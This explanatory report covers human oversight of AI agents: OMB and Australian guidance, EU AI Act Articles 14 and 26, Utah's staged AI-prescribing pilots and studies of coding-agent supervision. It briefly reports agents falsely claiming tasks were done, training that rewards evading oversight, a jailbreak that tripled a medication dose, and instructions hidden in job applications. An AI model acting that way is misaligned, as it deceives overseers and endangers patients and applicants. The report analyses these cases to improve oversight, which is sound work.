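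### Present status and coverage of agents

M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, FedScoop reports. It kept the chief AI officers and governance boards that the Biden administration introduced, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The September 2026 order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" did not require them to reissue older documents, and it left the legal definition unchanged for the time being (National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026)).

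OMB does not mention agents in the memorandum, but its definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems, so the rules cover them. For high-impact uses, agencies must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. They do not have to record which actions an agent may take or who can stop it at night. The US cybersecurity agency CISA helped write a separate guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) calls the first dedicated federal guidance on the cybersecurity risks of agents.

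Version 2.0 of Australia's policy took effect on 15 December 2025, but the first of its new duties began on 15 June 2026 and the rest take effect in December 2026 (DTA, 2026). It is therefore too early to know whether use case owners prevent mistakes.

Australia addresses agents directly in the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) announced on 4 June 2026. Under the addendum, agencies "must" identify each agent's responsibilities and make people accountable for the resulting decisions. The DTA suggests extending this to systems with several agents and to outside suppliers. Authorised staff should be able to watch an agent in real time, intervene, and pause or stop it.

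The DTA also says agencies must confirm that their data is good enough for the agent's level of autonomy before they move beyond early design or experiments. A careful check might have revealed that the rent agent was using last year's income. The addendum's legal weight is unclear, because the DTA calls it "best practice guidance" that agencies "are expected to apply", but many of its clauses use "must".

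The register does not yet reflect the addendum. Its required fields include the owner's name and the type of technology, such as generative AI, but it has no category for agents and no field for permitted actions. Owners could mention those actions in the general description but do not have to. Adding fields for what an agent may do and who can stop it would make the register much more useful to a central unit. These fields would not help with agents from outside government, such as the OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026.

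## The human overseer in the EU AI Act

Unlike the American guidance on federal hiring, the EU's AI Act treats AI that screens job applicants as high-risk whether or not a person reviews its output. It also requires human oversight and sets out what the overseer must be able to do.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system and sells it, or puts it into use, under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it. A company that builds an agent for its own use has both sets of duties. The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet the Act's definition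 of an AI system.

### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation left the wording of both articles unchanged.

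Some agents will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a hiring agent on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model sold after that date. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model always counts as a significant change, though it can alter the agent's behaviour more than a new screen layout would.

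The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions include human intervention in some cases. An employer that lets an agent reject applicants without human involvement may therefore break the law well before December 2027.

### Which agents need an overseer

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The city's rent-support agent would therefore probably be high-risk, even though a caseworker approves every decision.

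The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover the role of that caseworker. According to the law firms Arthur Cox and Addleshaw Goddard, the draft's reasoning is that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and therefore cannot change its classification. The draft was open for consultation until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A provider can still argue that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system. That argument would be hard to make for an agent that rejects job applicants.

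The shop's refund agent normally falls outside the high-risk categories, so neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to oversee it. The shop must still comply with the GDPR, and customers must know that they are dealing with AI. If the agent began to assess customers' creditworthiness, it would become high-risk.

The legal category is therefore a poor guide to how much money an agent could lose. A refund agent that can pay out $20,000 a week needs no overseer under these articles, whereas an agent that ranks applicants for a summer job does. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the shop still has to decide for itself how closely to supervise its refund agent.

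An employer can also take on a provider's duties by accident. For example, its recruiters might start using a general office agent it bought to rank CVs. This change of purpose may make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and it would then have to meet Article 14 itself. The original supplier would not have to hand over the technical documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

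### What the provider must design

Suppose a hotel chain buys an agent that reads applications, ranks applicants and sends rejections. Article 14, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column gives examples of how the agent's provider might make each one possible.

| The overseer must be able to | Possible design for the hiring agent |
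|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A warning that it often misreads foreign qualifications, and an alert if the rejection rate jumps |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the application before the agent's verdict |
| Interpret the output correctly | The job requirement the agent considers unmet, beside the relevant part of the CV |
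| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | A button that returns a rejected applicant to the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button that also freezes unsent emails |

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections therefore needs stronger measures than one that only drafts them.

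The requirement on automation bias is fairly weak. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, but can be aware of it and still approve a bad rejection. The five abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers considerable room to decide how much to build.

### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the hotel chain must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not define these words. The most sensible way to interpret them is to ask what a person would need in order to use the five abilities in Article 14.

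Competence would then include knowing the jobs as well as the software. An engineer might not realise that a ship's steward has the right experience for a hotel job. Training would cover this agent's known weaknesses, which the provider must describe in its instructions.

Authority here means the overseer's power to act on her own judgement. A recruiter who needs a hiring manager's consent to return someone to the shortlist can't override the agent on her own. Support presumably includes enough time, access to the records and somebody to call when the agent behaves strangely.

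The 2026 regulation did weaken a related duty. Providers and deployers of any AI system must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so an hour-long course for all staff would probably not be enough for the recruiter.

The hotel chain must also monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it has reason to think that the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. It must report any "serious incident" immediately, starting with the provider. The term includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental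 rights, so it could cover an agent's systematic rejection of older applicants.

These duties fall on the hotel chain as an organisation, and Article 26 does not require it to name an accountable owner. An employer could assign a well-trained recruiter to oversee the agent and still have no executive who answers for the agent's results.

The AI Act seems to require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify, although Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this duty is unclear. The provider's instructions must describe those measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". So the hotel chain probably has to carry out the measures but can choose how to staff them. If the instructions are vague, however, the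 deployer has little to follow.

### Overseeing 800 rejections a week

Suppose the hotel chain receives 1,000 applications a week and the agent proposes to reject 800 of them. The recruiter who oversees the agent has different tasks at each stage.

1. **Before launch**, she learns the agent's limits and tries it on last year's applications. The human resources director gives her written authority to override and stop it.
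2. **Before each rejection leaves**, she sees the application and the agent's reason. She can approve the rejection or return the applicant to the shortlist without asking the hiring manager.
3. **When she sees a pattern**, such as the rejection of everyone with a career break, she stops the agent at once. Unsent rejections stay unsent, applications stay open and booked interviews go ahead.
4. **After a stop**, she passes the cases to the director, who decides whether the agent may restart. The company makes any reports to the provider and the authority.

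The human overseer's authority has to come from her employer, because the AI system's provider can supply a stop button but cannot protect her from a manager who is angry that she used it.

The AI Act does not say that a person must approve every rejection. According to Nannini and colleagues, whether approval must come first depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. Later review is a weaker safeguard, even though a company can reopen an application until it fills the job, because a rejected applicant may accept another job in the meantime and few will ask for a review. The GDPR also limits automated decisions, so it is safer to have a person approve each rejection before it is sent.

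Reviewing 800 rejections a week at two minutes each also takes nearly 27 hours, or about two-thirds of a full-time job. If the company gives the recruiter five hours, she has 22 seconds for each applicant. She would still have the training and the authority, but it would be hard to say she had the necessary support.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act requires at least two overseers for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Where the law allows a stadium to look for banned visitors in this way, its staff may not act on a match until two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's logs must identify them.

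The word "separately" affects how many errors the second check catches. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, they will both accept only 1% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and agrees without checking, the figure stays at 10%.

EU or national law can waive the two-reviewer rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can be especially harmful because it might lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. Even with a waiver, police may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a match from recorded footage.

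No similar rule covers hiring or credit. A company could still require two people to approve an agent's most serious actions, as banks require two signatures on a large payment.

### The objection that agents are too fast and too complex

The five abilities in Article 14 are easiest to apply to a system that produces one output at a time. A recruiter can compare a score with the CV and ignore the score if it looks wrong. An agent might read the CV, change the applicant's record, send a rejection and offer the interview slot to someone else within a few seconds. By the time the recruiter notices a mistake, another applicant may have accepted the slot.

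Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent faces unfamiliar situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to. The hotel chain may have one for a database record, but not for a rejection that an applicant has already read.

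The overseer may also receive false information. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported completing tasks when the systems they were working on showed otherwise. They also warn that training can reward a model for evading oversight, so instructing it to cooperate is not enough. The recruiter's screen should therefore show the email server's record of sent messages rather than the agent's account.

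Even the provider may not know why the agent acted as it did, because another company often supplies the language model. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act requires model developers to disclose enough for the provider to meet Article 14. The hotel chain, the software company and the model developer could each have part of the information needed to explain a bad rejection.

Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented. The recruiter, with 22 seconds per applicant, would be in that position.

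### Approval, narrower authority or no deployment

These problems are most serious when oversight means watching an agent and stopping it in time. Article 14 also allows measures built into the system, which can work before anything goes wrong. For example, if the agent needs the recruiter's approval before each rejection, the recruiter has time to think, however fast the agent works.

Nannini and colleagues propose that checkpoints hold only the steps that depend on the pending decision. While one rejection waits for the recruiter's decision, for example, the agent can continue with other applications, but it cannot give away that applicant's interview slot. Even so, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that extensive oversight can remove much of the benefit of autonomy.

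The company can also give the agent less authority. If the agent's login does not allow it to send email, nobody has to catch a bad email before it goes out. Nannini and colleagues, like IMDA, prefer such technical limits to instructions that a model may not follow.

Nannini and colleagues summarise a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026: without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. The hiring agent combines all three, and its input is untrusted because strangers write the applications and could hide instructions in them. Taking away its power to send rejections removes the autonomous action, though its rankings can still be unfair.

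If neither checkpoints nor narrower authority reduce the risk enough, the only option left is not to deploy the agent. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. For example, a hiring agent that remembers past decisions might gradually become stricter although nobody changed its rules. Its provider could then no longer show that the agent on the market behaves like the one it assessed.

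If a high-risk agent cannot be effectively overseen, it fails Article 14, and assigning a recruiter to watch it does not change that. This may frustrate companies that want to use such agents, but it answers part of the objection, because the Act does not guarantee that every agent can be overseen.

### Draft standards and missing guidance

The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The May draft deals with classification instead, although Management Solutions reports that it also discusses agentic systems. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The 2026 regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but adds no rules for overseeing agents.

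A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is more specific. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes reaction times, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible, so the drafters have at least taken up the main practical objections.

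*AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A hotel chain that only buys an agent may find less in the standard about choosing a recruiter to oversee it or deciding how many hours she needs.

It is also unclear how strictly auditors will test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that methods will range from checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. An auditor using a checklist might check whether someone has told the recruiter about automation bias. In an experiment, the auditor could add 20 rejections known to be wrong to the recruiter's weekly 800 and count how many she catches. If she catches only six, the hotel chain needs to change her workload, her screen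 or the agent's authority, even if she passed the checklist.

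## Utah's prescribing pilot: authority granted in stages

Utah is piloting an AI that prescribes acne treatments, and has written rules for when an organisation may check it less closely because it has worked well. The EU AI Act has no such rules for AI systems. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 alongside others, including one for postpartum physical therapy, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

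A patient pays about $5 a month for an app from Nolla Health, a New York startup. She scans her face and enters her medical history. The AI scores her acne from clear to severe, weighs the score against her history, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that no state other than Utah allows this. The AI has a lot of authority, since prescribing normally requires a licence, but little autonomy, because it can only choose from a short list of treatments.

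### What the state fixed in advance

*Meet Your New AI Doctor* (The Gold Report, 2026) dates the signing of the agreement to 22 September, two weeks before the launch. The list contains eight medicines, all creams or gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples, and rules out pills, hormonal treatments and isotretinoin (Accutane). The agreement also sets "hard stops", conditions under which the AI must not prescribe, including severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and being under 18.

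Every prescription carries a physician's name and licence, and patients can consult a human physician for free at any hour. Before it enrols anyone, Nolla must either have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. It sends the state a safety summary every month and a fuller report every quarter, with agreement rates, hard stops, escalations and complaints.

Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The state can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

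The named physician is less accountable than she appears. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah under an earlier agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Under that agreement, the state licensing division will not pursue disciplinary action against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes similar relief for certain clinicians affiliated with Nolla. Patients can still sue, but the physician has less reason to fear losing her licence over prescriptions issued in her name that she has never read.

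### The stages

For the first 100 patients, two Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself, and physicians then review all of them weekly. After that, they review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, but the state's own account, used here, is probably more reliable.

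Nolla can advance only after it has reached 100 patients, physicians have agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases, the AI has missed no hard stops, and the state has approved the move.

Doctronic's pilot, live since January 2026, has a similar structure. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* describes another pilot with a similar structure, for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. The table shows Doctronic's terms as first signed.

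| | Nolla Health | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Issues new acne prescriptions | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews some psychiatric drugs |
| Physicians approve each case first | 100 patients | 250 patients | 250 renewals |
| Physicians review each case afterwards | Next 400 | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 |
| Agreement needed to advance | At least 95% | No figure | More than 98% |

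### Results from the renewal pilot

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during its first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that in the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases, which raised the share of recommendations approved by either physician to 97%.

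That second figure is biased upward, because only the disagreements got a second review. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved. Since 91% would fail Nolla's threshold and 97% would pass it, an agreement that sets a percentage should also define what counts as agreement.

The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians time, but the tuned system would differ somewhat from the one they had tested.

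After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. The results therefore show how the AI performs when a physician approves every renewal, but provide little evidence of what will happen once physicians stop doing so.

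### What 100 or 500 cases without an error can show

If the reviewers find no errors in Nolla's first stage of 100 cases, the AI's true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, which falls to 0.6% after 500 cases without an error.

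The 95% threshold, however, allows Nolla up to five disagreements in 100 cases. If all five were the AI's errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 10%. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would still pass about 29% of the time by chance.

The requirement to miss no hard stops is stricter, but 100 patients are a weak test of it because only those who should trigger a hard stop count. If there are five of them and the AI stops all five, the upper bound on its miss rate is 45%. Testers could lower that bound faster by inventing patients than by waiting for more real ones, such as pregnant patients, to sign up. If the AI caught all of 300 invented patients who should each trigger a hard stop, the bound would fall to 1%. The state says outside auditors will stress-test the pilots' guardrails, which could supply this evidence.

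Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company also tested its AI on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal test cases. If that figure covers all 10,000, there were up to 400 disagreements, and reviewers would probably learn more about the AI's weaknesses from studying them than from the first 100 patients. But the company ran these tests itself. Fadul called the first stage "just a chance to do it live", and if nobody expects the AI to fail that stage, the reviews may not be very careful.

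### When the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors gives an upper bound on the error rate of 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500, twice the original figures. Having two physicians approve each prescription helps, but there are some errors that neither can detect. For example, if a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, the AI and both physicians work from the same wrong answer.

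The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the state showed its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, since it suggests that the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion. But it also makes agreement an imprecise measure of error. If competent physicians often disagree about a renewal, a reviewer's disagreement with the AI doesn't show which of them was wrong.

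The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the AI stays the same. Under Utah's original terms for Doctronic, 250 cases of any kind could complete the first stage, so routine blood pressure renewals alone might have let the AI renew blood thinners without prior approval. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. Nolla may face the same problem if it extends the service to patients as young as 13, as Fadul eventually hopes to do.

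Ordinary patients also reveal little about deliberate misuse, because 500 of them could use the system without anyone trying to trick it. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a dose of pain medication. They used the company's public chatbot, and the Utah pilot has some separate safeguards.

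### What a monthly sample can catch

Utah requires review of a share of cases rather than a fixed number, so the sample size depends on how many patients Nolla has. If the error rate is *p*, a random sample of *m* cases contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a month and physicians check 20 of them. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the sample has only an 18% chance of including a wrong one.

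Over a year, physicians would check 240 cases and have a 91% chance of catching at least one error, assuming they recognise errors when they see them. By then the AI would have issued about 24 wrong prescriptions. To have a 95% chance of catching an error within one month, physicians would need to check about 300 cases, which is more prescriptions than the AI issues in a month.

A monthly sample of this size can therefore reveal a sudden collapse in quality but not a small, steady error rate. This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also checks in with patients weekly, which might reveal a bad reaction before the sample does. For a drug that can cause internal bleeding, physicians should keep checking every case or at least sample far more of them.

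### Whether reaching a count should loosen oversight

A count by itself measures only how much work the AI has done. Nolla's terms combine the count with an error threshold, which makes them better than those of GovTech's phased rollout in Singapore, for which no safety standard was public. They are also better than Doctronic's original agreement, which listed agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gave no number. The state now says that missing a benchmark stops a company from advancing.

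The rules for returning to closer review are less complete. A severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure returns every case to physician review, but the state does not list a fall in physicians' agreement with Nolla as a trigger. If physicians began to disagree with 15% of the sampled prescriptions and none of these events occurred, Nolla could keep prescribing unless the state chose to step in.

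Utah could add a trigger for this, but it should not rely on a single month. If the AI's true agreement rate were 95%, a monthly sample of 20 would contain two or more disagreements about a quarter of the time. Utah could instead pool three months of cases and restore full review after seven disagreements in 60. That rule would trigger about 3% of the time at 95% agreement, and about 82% of the time if agreement had fallen to 85%. A major change to the model should also restore full review, as with BNY's payments agent.

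### Objections from medical groups

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), an advisory body, asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work.

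The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to ask about new side effects and drug interactions, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. These were good reasons not to suspend the first stage, but a weaker answer to the board's main worry about renewals without a physician's judgement.

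The state has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and its office for AI policy now has a joint working group with the board. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. That is an improvement, because a company that needs 95% agreement from reviewers to advance should not have sole control over them.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in limiting competition, as Nolla and Doctronic do in reducing supervision. But a blood thinner can still be dangerous for a patient with an ulcer, even if the doctor who warns about it is worried about her income.

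John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to any AI practising medicine on its own. He told the Los Angeles Times that it would have to meet the same very high standards as humans, and that he did not think it could. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, answered that acne creams carry much less risk than many other drugs and that some are already sold without a prescription. His answer is convincing for the eight medicines on the list, but it would not apply to birth control, which Nolla is exploring.

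## What people do when they supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide much more evidence about supervision than Utah's pilots do, because the software can record what an agent asked permission to do and how the person answered. That person is usually the developer who gave the agent its task.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code users approve each action. They can switch to full automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

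### How supervision changes with experience

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn takes about 45 seconds.

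These figures don't prove that experience changed anyone's habits. The approval data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Some newcomers may also have approved actions by hand only because that was the default.

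### Complacency or closer watching

One explanation for the rise in automatic approval is complacency, a form of automation bias in which people stop checking after hundreds of sessions without a disaster. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. People who let the agent run have to interrupt it when it goes wrong, which people who approve each action rarely need to do. This would explain why interruptions rose along with automatic approvals.

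Experienced users still let about 10 in 11 turns run without interruption. The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer who watches closely for bad code can still miss a command that copies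 customer data.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other precautions. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This favours the complacency explanation, at least for risky actions.

Anthropic's study does not measure what share of harmful actions users stop at each level of experience, which it would need to know to settle the question. Anthropic nevertheless advises policymakers not to require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells agents that such a rule would slow down, but research on how people respond to approval requests gives the advice some support.

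### What people approve

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Accepting that many could be careless or sensible, depending on how many of the requests were bad.

Survey evidence suggests that some supervision of coding agents is careless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

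Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so the difference doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. However, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

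The survey has other limits. Approving a harmless action without close review can be reasonable, and people may misreport their own habits. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people answered suspiciously fast.

An experiment can measure supervisors' mistakes directly because the researcher knows which requests are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an invented assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

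People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions classed as overreach. That figure depends partly on the classification, which included a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would welcome such a call, and 88% of these participants approved it. Without it, the approval rate falls to 32%. Participants may also have been more relaxed than they would be at work, because no real money or messages were involved.

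### Missed defects

Supervisors of coding agents also have to judge the finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks to complete with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a defect. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

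Participants submitted code that still had the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but in 23 they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. They could have exposed the billing defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

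People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Extra time may help people find defects, but fixing a defect once it is found also takes time. The difference therefore does not prove that people who missed the defect would have caught it if they had spent longer.

The tasks were small, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The experiment also had no group reviewing code written by a human colleague, so it cannot separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of reading someone else's code.

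Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment on websites designed to manipulate their users. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen, noticed less of the rest of the page and found the work more taxing.

### Mental load and "AI brain fry"

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about the mental strain of using AI. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI reported what the researchers call "AI brain fry", mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. The share was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, ITPro reports.

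Workers whose AI needed a high degree of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026).

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) says constant monitoring "can drive mental fatigue". That may well be true, but a survey of this kind can only show that monitoring and fatigue are correlated. Companies may give the most agents to people whose jobs were already exhausting, and tired people may find the same oversight harder.

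*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on reading code, provides better evidence of cause. It reports that AI assistance increased the workload of understanding code, regardless of the code's length or the reader's experience. The proposed reason is that readers must manage the exchange with the AI as well as understand the code.

Developers may find supervising agents demanding even when agents reduce their overall workload. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. An employer who asks only whether agents save time would miss how demanding the supervision is.

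*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to keep track of an agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions. A supervisor who switches between five agents has to remember all of this for each one.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A simple calculation gives an upper limit. If *N* agents each make *r* requests an hour, and each review takes *t* hours, the supervisor's load is:

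load = *N* × *r* × *t*

Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each agent makes 12 requests an hour, and a proper review takes one minute. The agents then create 120 minutes of reviewing every hour. If they move on to other work and keep making requests, the backlog grows by 60 requests an hour. After eight hours, 480 requests are waiting, which would take another full working day to review.

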